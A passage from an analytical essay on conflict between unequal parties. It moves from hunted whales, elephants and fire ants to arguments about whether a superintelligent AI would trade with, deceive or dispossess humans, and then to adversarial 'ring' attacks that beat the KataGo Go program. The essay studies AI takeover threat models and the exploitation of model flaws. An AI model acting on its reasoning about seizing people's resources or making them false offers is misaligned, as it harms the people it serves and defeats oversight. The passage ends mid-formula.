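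Elephants can also tell one group of people from another. In Amboseli National Park in Kenya, Maasai herders sometimes clash with elephants over water and grazing, and Maasai men sometimes spear them, particularly after an elephant has killed someone. Kamba men, who mostly farm, rarely threaten elephants inside the park. McComb, Shannon and colleagues (2014), in *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues*, recorded 35 people, each saying in their own language, "Look, look over there, a group of elephants is coming." They played the recordings to 47 elephant families from a hidden loudspeaker 50 metres away, 142 times in total, and waited at least a week before playing another to the same family.

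The elephant families were more likely to bunch together defensively, and to raise or lower their trunks to smell for the speaker, when they heard Maasai men than when they heard Kamba men. They also retreated more often from the voices of Maasai men than from those of Maasai women or boys, who don't usually hunt elephants. McComb and colleagues then altered the pitch and resonance of some recordings to make men sound more like women and women more like men. The elephants still reacted more strongly to the recordings that men had made, so they must have been using other cues, perhaps differences in intonation or breathiness.

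All the speakers had said the same harmless thing, so the elephants were reacting to who was speaking, which is a very refined form of threat recognition. An elephant that knew why Maasai men spear elephants might behave the same way, so the experiment doesn't rule out such knowledge, but the results can be explained without it.

Both experiments also suggest that elephants adjust to what an attacker can do. At the Kruger waterholes, elephants sometimes charged and attacked the loudspeaker when they heard lions, but never when they heard people. In Amboseli, they approached in only one of 32 playbacks of Maasai men, although in earlier work by the same research group they had commonly mobbed the sound of lions. An adult elephant can drive off a lion but may be killed if it charges men with spears. Sperm whales may have adjusted similarly when they stopped fighting whalers the way they fought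 killer whales.

Animals do not always see people as predators. In *Not just 'super-predators'*, a review of how wildlife responds to people, Zenth and Blumstein (2025) criticise research on the human "super predator" for making avoidance look like the norm, and argue that tolerance and attraction are just as normal. They also argue that an animal's response depends largely on how people have treated it and its ancestors. Japanese sika deer, for example, avoid open land and become more active at night where people hunt them heavily. In Nara, where people have protected them for about 1,300 years for spiritual reasons, they approach visitors for food.

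This is consistent with the findings from Kruger, where people do hunt, mostly illegally. It shows that animals often learn or lose their fear of people depending on how people treat them. In either case, the animals may not know the reasons for that treatment, since the deer at Nara presumably know nothing about religion and the whales presumably knew nothing about the market for lamp oil.

Zenth and Blumstein point out that an animal that is unsure what it is facing may do best to flee, because ignoring a real threat is far worse than running from something harmless. An animal that runs from a voice may therefore not even have concluded that the speaker is a predator.

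### Does evasion require a theory of the hunter?

A whale that swims away from a boat might have some idea of what the men in it are trying to do, or it might only predict where the boat will go. The American philosopher Donald Davidson set a high standard for understanding what others are trying to do. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a collection of his essays, he argues that we can't work out what someone wants from behaviour alone, because people act on their beliefs as well as their desires.

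His example is a climber who wants to see into the next valley. She can climb an easy mountain that may not give her the view or a hard one that certainly will. Her choice depends on how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks the easy mountain is to give her the view. If she climbs the hard one, she may expect no view from the easy one, or she may think she is quite unlikely to miss the view there but care too much about it to take the risk. An observer can't tell from the choice alone which explanation is right, but one who already knows how she values the outcomes can learn something about her beliefs from it.

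Davidson held that an interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the other party is mostly right about the world and reasonably consistent, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that he later divided it into a principle of correspondence, which treats the other's beliefs as largely true, and a principle of coherence, which treats them as largely rational. Interpreters judge truth and rationality from their own standpoint, so in practice they credit the other party with many of the beliefs they hold themselves.

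Having one belief requires having many others. Davidson says that to wonder whether you are seeing a black snake, you must already believe that a snake is an animal, that it has no feet, that it is smaller than a mountain, and indefinitely many other things. By the same reasoning, a whale could not suppose that whalers wanted oil for lamps, because it would need beliefs about lamps, burning and darkness indoors, and it lacked the concepts to form them.

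But whales and whalers could both keep track of where the boat and the whale were, and both had to deal with the whale's need to come up to breathe. A whale would need little more than this to form a rough idea that the men were trying to reach it. That idea would already be a model of the men's immediate aim, though not of what they wanted the whale for.

Davidson would probably not have granted whales even that much. He holds that to have any concept, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken. An earthworm can tell moist soil from dry, but he does not think it has the concept of moisture. He acknowledges that many philosophers and psychologists set a lower standard, which the whales might meet.

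Evasion, however, does not depend on who is right. Davidson writes that nature could program a creature "to evade its enemies and preserve its health and comfort" without what he calls thought. He imagines a robot built to survive among competitors and enemies, with sensors, defensive strategies and the ability to learn, and says that none of this amounts to thinking. If he is right, a creature without thought could not understand an opponent but could still resist one. A whale could escape without any view of the men's aims if it had learned that pain follows the approach of a rowing boat and that a boat falls behind when the whale swims upwind.

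If the hunters changed their equipment, a whale that believed people were hunting it would have reason to avoid any vessel that turned towards it, even one of an unfamiliar kind, but a whale that had only linked rowing boats with harpoons would have to learn again. We can't tell from the strike rates which possibility is closer to the truth, because they all come from whalers who used the same method.

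### The limits of escape

By becoming harder to strike, the whales made each sighting less profitable for the whalers, but this was not coercion. To threaten the whalers, a whale would have had to make them understand that it would attack if they came closer and leave them alone if they did not. A whale could defend itself locally by ramming a boat and destroying it or frightening off the crew.

The whales also could not end the conflict by yielding. Many animal contests end when one side gives way, as when the lighter of two spiders leaves the web to the heavier one. This works because the winner wants the web. A herd that gave up its feeding ground would not have stopped the whalers, who had come for the whales and could follow them.

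Even if the whales had known what the whalers wanted, they would have had little to offer. The whalers wanted oil, and a whale could not give up its oil and survive. If the whales had also been able to communicate, they might at best have negotiated over numbers, giving up some whales to spare others. Understanding an opponent's aim helps to reach terms only if there is an outcome both sides prefer to continued fighting.

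Not knowing what the whalers wanted, or how people pursue what they want, handicapped the whales more when the methods changed. In the second half of the nineteenth century, whalers began to use steam-powered boats and guns that fired explosive harpoons. Swimming upwind does little against a ship that doesn't depend on the wind, and a gun can reach whales that a hand harpoon can't. The whales had learned to escape one kind of attack, but they couldn't foresee that people who wanted oil would keep looking for better ways to get it.

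Land animals have met similar difficulties. Zenth and Blumstein cite research showing that elk changed their use of habitat less when hunters shot them with rifles from several hundred metres away than when bowhunters had to come close. Long range separates the danger from the signs that would let an elk learn to avoid it. In National Geographic's *Elephants hear age, gender, ethnicity in human voices*, McComb says that elephants are very good at avoiding dangerous situations but can't adapt fast enough when people do something dramatically different, such as using automatic weapons.

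## Ants and people: harm without an opponent

People most often compare the relationship between a superintelligent AI (one far more intelligent than humans in every field) and humans to the one between humans and ants. In this comparison, the stronger party has no interest in the weaker and harms it while doing something else, unlike whalers, who set out to kill whales.

### Hawking's anthill

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version in a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, reproduced in Max Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A teacher of AI told him that software had no motives or evil morality, and that the danger lay in complex code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that malice was not the problem. He worried about competence, because a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble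 if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The person in charge need not hate ants, but it is "too bad for the ants." Hawking repeated the passage almost word for word in his last writings, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

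Hawking's example shows, as he intended, that severe harm requires no hostility. The story also seems to involve no contest, for two other reasons. The engineer gains nothing from the ants' deaths, which are a side effect of the reservoir, and the ants can do nothing to delay the dam. This is still a conflict in the wide sense, because the dam hinders the ants even though they don't hinder it, but not in the narrow sense, because the ants know nothing about the project.

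Neither feature necessarily carries over to AI. In the same exchange, Hawking, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, warned that an extremely intelligent AI would probably seek more resources whatever its goal. He added that people might lose theirs as a result. An AI that took people's electricity would gain from their loss. Unlike the ants facing the engineer's reservoir, people also build the more capable party and might be able to cut off its electricity.

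### Fire ants in Australia

Some ants, unlike Hawking's, do get in people's way. The red imported fire ant, a South American species with a painful sting, attacks livestock and native animals and damages crops and electrical equipment. Australian authorities detected it in Brisbane in 2001 and have been trying to eradicate it since. They now aim to rid the country of it by 2032.

GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026), an independent review by a consultancy, reports that governments had invested A$367 million by 2017 and then committed another A$411.4 million for the ten years to 2027. After a 2021 review recommended a stronger effort, they committed A$592.8 million for 2023 to 2027. The Queensland Government (2026) says it has also put A$61 million into a separate programme to suppress the ants where they are densest, with A$10.5 million more in its budget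 for 2026–27.

Most of the treatment relies on the ants to deliver the poison. The bait is corn grit soaked in soybean oil, with an active ingredient added. Foraging ants carry the granules home, where the ingredient circulates through the colony, according to the National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *Granular treatment (bait)*. One type of bait contains a growth regulator, which the NSW Government compares to a contraceptive. The queen lays fewer eggs and no new workers develop. Once the existing workers die of natural causes, the queen starves because none are left to feed her. The process can take up to three months. Where the ants pose an immediate threat to people or animals, teams can use a faster poison, and they can also inject insecticide into a nest.

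All this depends on knowing how ants behave. The Department of Agriculture (2025) reports that trials showed the ants keep foraging in winter, which allowed the programme to extend its treatment season. People therefore understand fairly well that a colony aims to find food, share it and keep its queen alive, while the ants have no comparable understanding of people.

Even so, the results are mixed. According to the Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews*, the 2021 review found that the programme had slowed the ants' spread to about 4.9 km a year, compared with 48 km in the United States and 80 km in China. It also found that eradication was still technically possible but needed more money and major changes in strategy. In 2024–25, teams treated 577,289 hectares, 71% of their target, but spent slightly more than the year's treatment budget. That works out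 at about A$155 a hectare instead of the planned A$109. GHD rated its confidence in the programme "Amber", on a five-point scale from green to red, and did not assess whether eradication is technically feasible.

Estimates of the infested area also differ. Reece Pianta (2026), in *Australia is finally beating fire ants*, puts it at 850,000 hectares, up from about 600,000, and blames years of underfunding. He is calling for more money on behalf of the Invasive Species Council, but he also reports that teams have begun to treat the core of the infestation after years of focusing on its edges. A November 2026 news report from Head Topics, *Multiple-queen fire ant colony found in Auburn as NSW scales up response*, gives about 700,000 hectares.

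That report followed fire ant detections in Sydney, far south of the main infestation. In September 2026, authorities found fire ants at a freight facility in Enfield. On 23 November, Xinhua's *Second imported fire ant nest detected in Sydney* (2026) reported that they had found and destroyed another nest, in Auburn. Two days later, it emerged that live ants remained at the site and that the colony had several queens. Colonies of this rare type are bigger and harder to eradicate, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026). Australian authorities have eradicated seven other incursions, all linked to ports and airports, according to Head Topics.

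Australians have to consider the moves of fire ants. They need to know when the ants forage, how far they spread, and that they can float to new ground on floodwater. Pianta cites modelling by The Australia Institute, a think tank, which estimates that an established population would cost the country over A$2 billion a year. Ants that impose a cost like this are worth fighting, even though they don't know they are imposing it. This counts against the argument that people would not be a superior AI's opponents because it would have no more need to consider our moves than we have to consider those of ants.

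The ants hold out because they are numerous, hidden and quick to multiply, and because people want to remove every colony without poisoning the suburbs around them. People also hinder their own efforts. GHD lists funding delays, staff shortages and public mistrust of the chemicals among the programme's difficulties, and the ants spread mainly when people move soil and materials. An AI might have none of these handicaps. Humans are also large, easy to find and slow to reproduce, so we can't infer much from the fire ants about how long people could hold out. But the case does show that far greater intelligence and a much better understanding of the other side don't guarantee a quick victory.

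### Why people do not trade with ants

If fighting ants is this expensive, it might be cheaper to give them something in exchange for leaving. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argues that ants could do a great deal that people would pay for, and that we could get hardly any of it by force. At best, we can kill them and take their dirt and a few crumbs. She is responding to an exchange that she says sometimes comes up in discussions of advanced AI, in which one person suggests that AI might trade with us instead of killing us, and another answers that we don't trade with ants. That answer assumes that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't simply take, which Grace thinks is broadly wrong.

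One of her proposed trades is cleaning. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Grace raises the wage to $5 to draw them away from foraging. She estimates that a colony moves about 70 grams a day if it takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass. That is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. These figures are very rough, and they don't fit together well, since a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must be able to carry far more than 70 grams. But ants would have a much greater advantage over people in narrow pipes or on the outside of a skyscraper.

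Another trade would require no work. The ants would leave the house, and in return the owner would put a plate of honey in the garden, or just not kill them. Both sides would gain, because killing ants takes effort.

Grace argues that these trades don't happen because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes similarly argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can make a covenant with animals, because they don't understand our speech and so can't accept or transfer a right. This obstacle would not exist between people and an AI that uses language. Grace concludes that the ant comparison fails as an argument that AI wouldn't trade with people. She concedes that humans will at some stage be less useful to AI than ants that could communicate would be to us, but points out that a creature without useful skills can still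 offer to get out of the way.

Critics of her argument reply that ants lack more than a language. An ant can carry a crumb, but it probably can't represent a clean floor, divide up a building with its nestmates or remember a promise. If so, even a perfect translator would not help, because the ant could not understand the offer. Grace partly anticipates this objection, allowing that ants might also have too few concepts and lack the memory and stable identity they would need to keep a commitment made five minutes earlier.

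The critics think an AI might find us deficient in a similar way. Humans can understand an offer, remember it and keep their word, which is enough for trade with each other. But an AI that worked thousands of times faster might find us as hard to deal with as we would find a supplier who answers one letter a year. The objection weakens Grace's claim that communication is the main obstacle to trading with ants. It weakens her claim about people less, because simple bargains such as "stay out of this area and we will leave you alone" require few concepts and little speed.

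Another objection is that people communicate quite well with some animals and still don't trade with them. A dog understands many commands and works for food, but its owner decides what work it does and how much food it gets, and breeders have shaped its ancestors to be willing. Beekeepers calm a hive with smoke, take the honey and leave sugar syrup in its place. People can train and breed animals without their agreement, and a bee can't withhold honey to get better terms. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but still took their labour by force. A shared language makes trade possible, but the stronger party may still prefer to control the weaker one or take what it wants by force.

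What it prefers depends on its alternatives. Let $v$ be the value to an AI of what a person does for it and $w$ the cost of paying that person. Let $m$ be what the AI could get out of the person's land, energy and materials if it took them, and $k$ the cost of taking them, including the cost of any resistance. If the AI cares only about its own gain, it does better to trade as long as

$$v - w > m - k$$

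With ants, $m$ is close to zero and $k$ can be high, as the Australian programme shows, so almost any useful service would be worth trading for. With people and AI, $v$ might shrink as machines improve, and $m$ might be large.

An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them. Even a surgeon who types faster than anyone else in the hospital benefits from hiring a typist, because it frees her time for surgery. Economists call this comparative advantage. It explains why $v$ need not fall to zero, but it doesn't settle the AI's choice. If dictation software cost a fraction of the typist's salary, the surgeon would have no reason to keep paying him. A sufficiently advanced AI would likewise compare each person with the machine it could run on the same resources, and if the machine were more useful, the person might face something worse than unemployment.

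Language also makes it possible to deceive with false offers. People can deceive an ant colony without language, because they need only a signal that the colony responds to. The bait in Queensland, for example, signals food to the ants without revealing the poison. But people can't promise ants anything or make them even a false offer, because the recipient of an offer has to be able to understand a condition. Humans can understand conditions, so an AI could make them both real and false offers.

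### Harm that the weaker side cannot conceive

Grace's ants need to understand only a few simple terms. But even if the stronger party kept to those terms, it might still do things the ants had no concepts for. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that humans did what the ants wanted, as the ants' own concepts defined it. He then writes short memoirs by the humans who might have resulted.

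In the first memoir, people build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near. They do these tasks well but never develop science, so when a disease strikes the ants, nobody knows what to do. In the second memoir, people have more freedom. They still get deep satisfaction from killing an anteater close to a colony, and to get more of it they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. The farmers release each anteater right next to a colony and then spear it. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the farmers, but on average the arrangement maximises their satisfaction.

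Conitzer writes that if the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all. But they have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them even afterwards. He contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips because its goal was badly chosen, where people can see at once what went wrong. He warns that with a real superintelligence, we might never be able to know "what hit us."

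The humans in the second memoir have no wish to harm ants. They even provide the protection they appear to have promised, by killing anteaters whenever they appear near a nest. An ant that could form a view would probably count the people as allies and the anteaters as the enemy, but it would have identified the wrong opponent, because the ants are in a conflict with humans in the wide sense.

Restricting what people may do doesn't solve the ants' problem either. In a later memoir, people may inform the ants but not act for them. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many colonies. In another, people may take only actions that ants could recognise, such as turning an infected ant away from the nest. This prevents the farms but also stops people from using a fungicide.

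Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison with ants may be too extreme, and that humans might still be able to follow a smarter AI's reasoning with a lot of effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery. He finds it more realistic that an AI might be vastly superior to people in only some respects, and could do enormous damage before it was superior in all of them.

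Humans also have an advantage over ants that he gives little weight. They can suspect that something they have never conceived of is killing them, and they have sometimes protected themselves by acting on that suspicion. European ports quarantined ships against plague centuries before anyone knew of the bacterium, because people had recognised the threat from its pattern. Similarly, people in the ants' position might notice that anteaters had become more common since the spearmen arrived. This would not help against a harm that left no detectable pattern or came too fast for them to learn from it.

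### Equality, resentment and restraint

Hobbes thought that people fight because they are roughly equal. In *Leviathan*, he grants that they differ in strength and cleverness, but counts them as equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest," by secret plotting or by joining forces with others. Similar abilities give people similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people become enemies when they want the same thing and can't both have it. Fear is another reason to fight. Someone who expects an attack may do best to strike first, and to keep subduing others until no one left is powerful enough to endanger him.

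A very large gap in power would remove the weaker side's hope and the stronger side's fear, which are much of what makes people fight in Hobbes's account. Both sides would still want the same thing, but the stronger one would take it, and there might be no fight because the weaker one didn't resist. It is therefore reasonable to leave such cases out of a theory of war, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein does exclude vastly stronger AI from his models of war between AI and humanity. The weaker side would still lose what the stronger side took, whether or not a theory of war covers the case.

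Hobbes's low standard for equality also means that an AI could surpass people at almost everything and still be their equal, if it depended on a power supply that a few of them could cut by plotting together.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment," whatever we did to them. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Hume believed that people observe rules of justice because the rules are useful to everyone they bind, and the stronger party here would gain nothing from them.

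Hume's creatures are a better comparison for humans than ants are, because they are rational and could presumably talk. Grace's main reason for hope would therefore apply to them, but it would help them little. Even if they were useful, Hume expects absolute command on one side and servile obedience on the other, as with the dog and the beekeeper's hive. He assumes they cannot resist, so the resistance in $k$ in the formula above is zero. A creature whose work is valuable but who can neither refuse it nor retaliate is likely to end up a servant rather than a trading partner.

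A conflict in the wide sense can therefore continue despite a great gap in capability, because the stronger party's pursuits can still hinder the weaker one's. But the gap removes the weaker party's leverage, and with it the stronger party's selfish reason for restraint. Any remaining restraint has to come from the stronger party's kindness or from someone else who can hold it to account. An engineer might move his reservoir to save a rare species of ant, but only because he cared about the ants or because other people had passed a law to protect them. An AI might also leave people alone for reasons of its own, as some have argued, but people's safety would then depend on its aims and not on anything they could do in return.

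Hume adds a historical example in which the stronger side misjudged how much stronger it was. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to those peoples as humans do to animals, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. But these peoples could and did fight back. The power to retaliate restrains only an opponent who expects retaliation, so a weaker party can lose this protection while it is still dangerous if the stronger party doesn't understand what the weaker one can do.

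## Go programs: beating a stronger machine without understanding it

In chess and Go, people already face machines far more capable than they are. The rules fix both sides' aims in advance, so a person doesn't have to work out a Go program's aim, as a whale would have to work out a whaler's. Both players can also see the whole board. If a person still can't beat the program, it is because the program is more capable, not because of any confusion about aims.

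### Playing without a model of the opponent

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, which means that one side's gain is always the other's loss. (Games in which both sides can gain leave room for bargaining.) A player in a zero-sum game can choose sensibly without knowing anything about the opponent by following the maximin rule: find the worst result that each move could lead to, and choose the move whose worst result is best. If $u(a,b)$ is what the player gets when it plays $a$ and the opponent replies $b$, the rule picks the move that achieves

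$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b)$$

Suppose a program can make a safe move or a risky one, and its opponent can find the strong reply or only a weak one. The numbers are the points the program gains and the opponent loses:

| | Strong reply | Weak reply | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Risky move | −6 | 10 | −6 |

The program makes the safe move, which gets it at least 2 points. An opponent who reasons the same way gives the strong reply, because that loses at most 2 points and the weak reply could lose 10. But the program gets at least 2 points even if the opponent is a beginner, tosses a coin or is trying to lose, so it needs no model of the opponent's aims. It does give up the chance to win 10 points from an opponent who would have replied weakly.

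Because players take turns in chess and Go, a program applies the rule at every step. It assumes that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, that the program will then make its own best move, and so on. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for any computer to follow every line of play to the end. Programs such as KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, therefore use a neural network to pick out promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead along the most promising lines. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its search uses the same network to predict both players' moves, so in effect it treats every opponent as a copy of itself.

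### Dennett's chess computer

A person who plays against such a program has to anticipate moves she might never have found herself. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer. From the design stance, one works out its next move from its program, assuming that it runs as designed. From the physical stance, one traces what happens in its circuits. This is far too much work for a whole game, but it is the only way to predict a breakdown. Dennett thought the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict by either method.

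The player can still take the intentional stance. She assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and certain information about the board, and asks what the most rational move would be. She doesn't have to decide whether the computer really wants anything, because Dennett defines an intentional system as any system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He writes that a player is free to refuse to treat the computer this way, but must then accept losing to it.

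Dennett points out that the player may not be good enough to work out the best move, which limits the method. Against a much stronger machine, she can predict that it will probably win, but not how. He also warns that her predictions can fail where the machine's design has weaknesses, because she assumes it has none.

### The ring attack

KataGo had such a weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas KataGo's search treats the opponent as if it played like KataGo.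 Training started against early, weaker versions of KataGo because an untrained network would almost always lose to the full program.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. When KataGo played without search, it passed when it estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5%. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games this way. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing no longer affected the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

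They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary makes a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it misjudges such positions badly. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before it loses the ring.

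More search helped KataGo, but not enough to protect it from the adversary. The table gives the adversary's results against different search settings, measured in visits, or steps of looking ahead before each move. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
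| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. They had KataGo search five positions from games it had lost, with a billion visits for each, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

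The adversary loses to human amateurs who themselves lose to KataGo, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one flaw. A person can exploit it too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

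### What the attacker knew

In one of the published games, the expert arranged the stones so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict that move, since it is rational for a program that aims to win. They would also predict that KataGo will then save the ring, but it doesn't. To predict that failure, the expert had to know about a defect that can't be inferred from any assumption about KataGo's goal.

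This lends some support to an objection by the philosopher Stephen Stich, who criticises Dennett's reliance on "idealized rationality" and proposes a version of the theory without it. Dennett partly answers the objection by saying that we start by assuming a chess computer is rational and lower our estimate wherever its play reveals flaws. If someone's behaviour is too irrational for the intentional stance, we can sometimes learn how they tend to respond and rely on that, as a kind of design stance. A Go player who uses the ring attack does both, treating KataGo as rational until the ring is complete and as a machine with a known fault after that.

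The weaker player therefore had the better understanding of its opponent. The expert knew what KataGo was trying to do and where it would go wrong, while nothing in KataGo represented the expert's plan. Like the poisoned bait for fire ants, the attack was a form of deception that required no language, since it offered KataGo a move that looked good but was disastrous.

A program that followed the maximin rule exactly would be immune to such tricks, because the rule's guarantee holds against any opponent. KataGo is vulnerable because it only estimates how positions will turn out, and its estimates for rings are wrong. Self-play may be part of the reason, since a program that plays only itself rarely faces a trick it doesn't use. Similarly, host birds are under little pressure to adapt to cuckoos when most of them never meet one.

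### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version at a low search setting. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

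*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was the developers' own approach, which they had by then continued for longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The last column gives the computing power used to train the attacker as a share of that used to train the defender.

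| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, until December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, until December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, until May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
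| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The transformer had much less training than KataGo, which explains the 467%. It still reached the level of top human players with enough search, and it won two of three games against professionals.

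The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little compute. But the programs failed to learn the general idea of a ring, so the next variation beat them again. An amateur can stop nearly all of these ring attacks by capturing the stones inside.

Later work has not settled whether a Go program can learn this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined both types of network and reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result shows better resistance to old attacks. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also resisted old attacks but then lost to new ones.

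The latest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and their win rates may not apply to 2026 versions. KataGo's software now supports transformers too. The capability gap in ordinary play may also be narrower than it looks. In 2026, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of only two stones, apparently without this kind of trick.

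### Starting a piece behind

KataGo plays well without a model of its opponent as long as nobody exploits its flaw. A strong chess program has more use for such a model when it "gives odds", or starts with a handicap. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, plays people at odds on the website Lichess. When it starts without one of its knights, its position is probably lost against perfect play. Every move then has the same worst result, so the maximin rule can't choose between them. Suppose the opponent would make a fatal mistake 5% of the time after a quiet exchange of pieces and 40% of the time after a wild sacrifice. Without an estimate of these rates, Leela has no basis for choosing the sacrifice.

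Such an estimate can also change the choice between the safe and the risky move in the earlier example. If $q$ is the probability of a weak reply, the average results are

$$\text{risky: } -6(1-q) + 10q = 16q - 6$$

$$\text{safe: } 2(1-q) + 4q = 2 + 2q$$

The risky move is better if $q$ is above $4/7$, or about 57%. But if the safe move is enough to win, a player who only needs to win has no reason to take the risk, whatever $q$ is. A player who starts a knight down has no safe move that is enough to win.

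Leela's developers gave it a setting called "contempt", which makes it choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that when Leela gives odds by starting without a piece, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than finding the best moves. He adds that Leela often has to make its position even worse, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns on top of a missing knight. In one month of games without a knight, against opponents with an average rating of 2389, Leela scored 505 points from 551 blitz games and 57 from 61 slower ones, with half a point for a draw.

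The handicaps have since become larger. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) estimated that the program would play at 2300 to 2500 on the international federation's scale without a rook, which is about master level. Later that year, Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) introduced a network trained specially for odds. By 2026, the program was giving up its queen in return for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that it scored over 86% in the first 300 blitz games against strong players, including international masters and a grandmaster, after which the organiser allowed a slower time limit. Leela played these games with a network made for rook odds, so the network's training carried over to a different handicap.

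These scores don't show how much the model of the opponent contributed, since they don't include results for Leela with and without it under the same conditions. Fast games also favour the machine because people make more mistakes when short of time, but Leela did about as well in Sadler's small sample of slower games.

Leela's assumptions about its opponents concern their ability; their aims are already known. Dennett foresaw something similar in 1971, when he wrote that a computer's most rational move might depend on whether it had information about his inability to see four moves ahead and his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Leela's contempt is cruder because it applies to weaker players in general, not to one person's habits.

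### When modelling the other mind pays

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behavior from these. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites simulations in which very simple machines, with a few fixed states and rules, fight and cooperate without it. It also cites research that found that reasoning about what the other side thinks you think helps in unpredictable negotiations but isn't worth the effort in simpler ones.

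Gurney's own model sets out when an AI in a conflict should make the effort. It should do so if

$$\lambda_1\, IA + \lambda_2\,(1 - AT) + \lambda_3\,|RS - 1| > \theta$$

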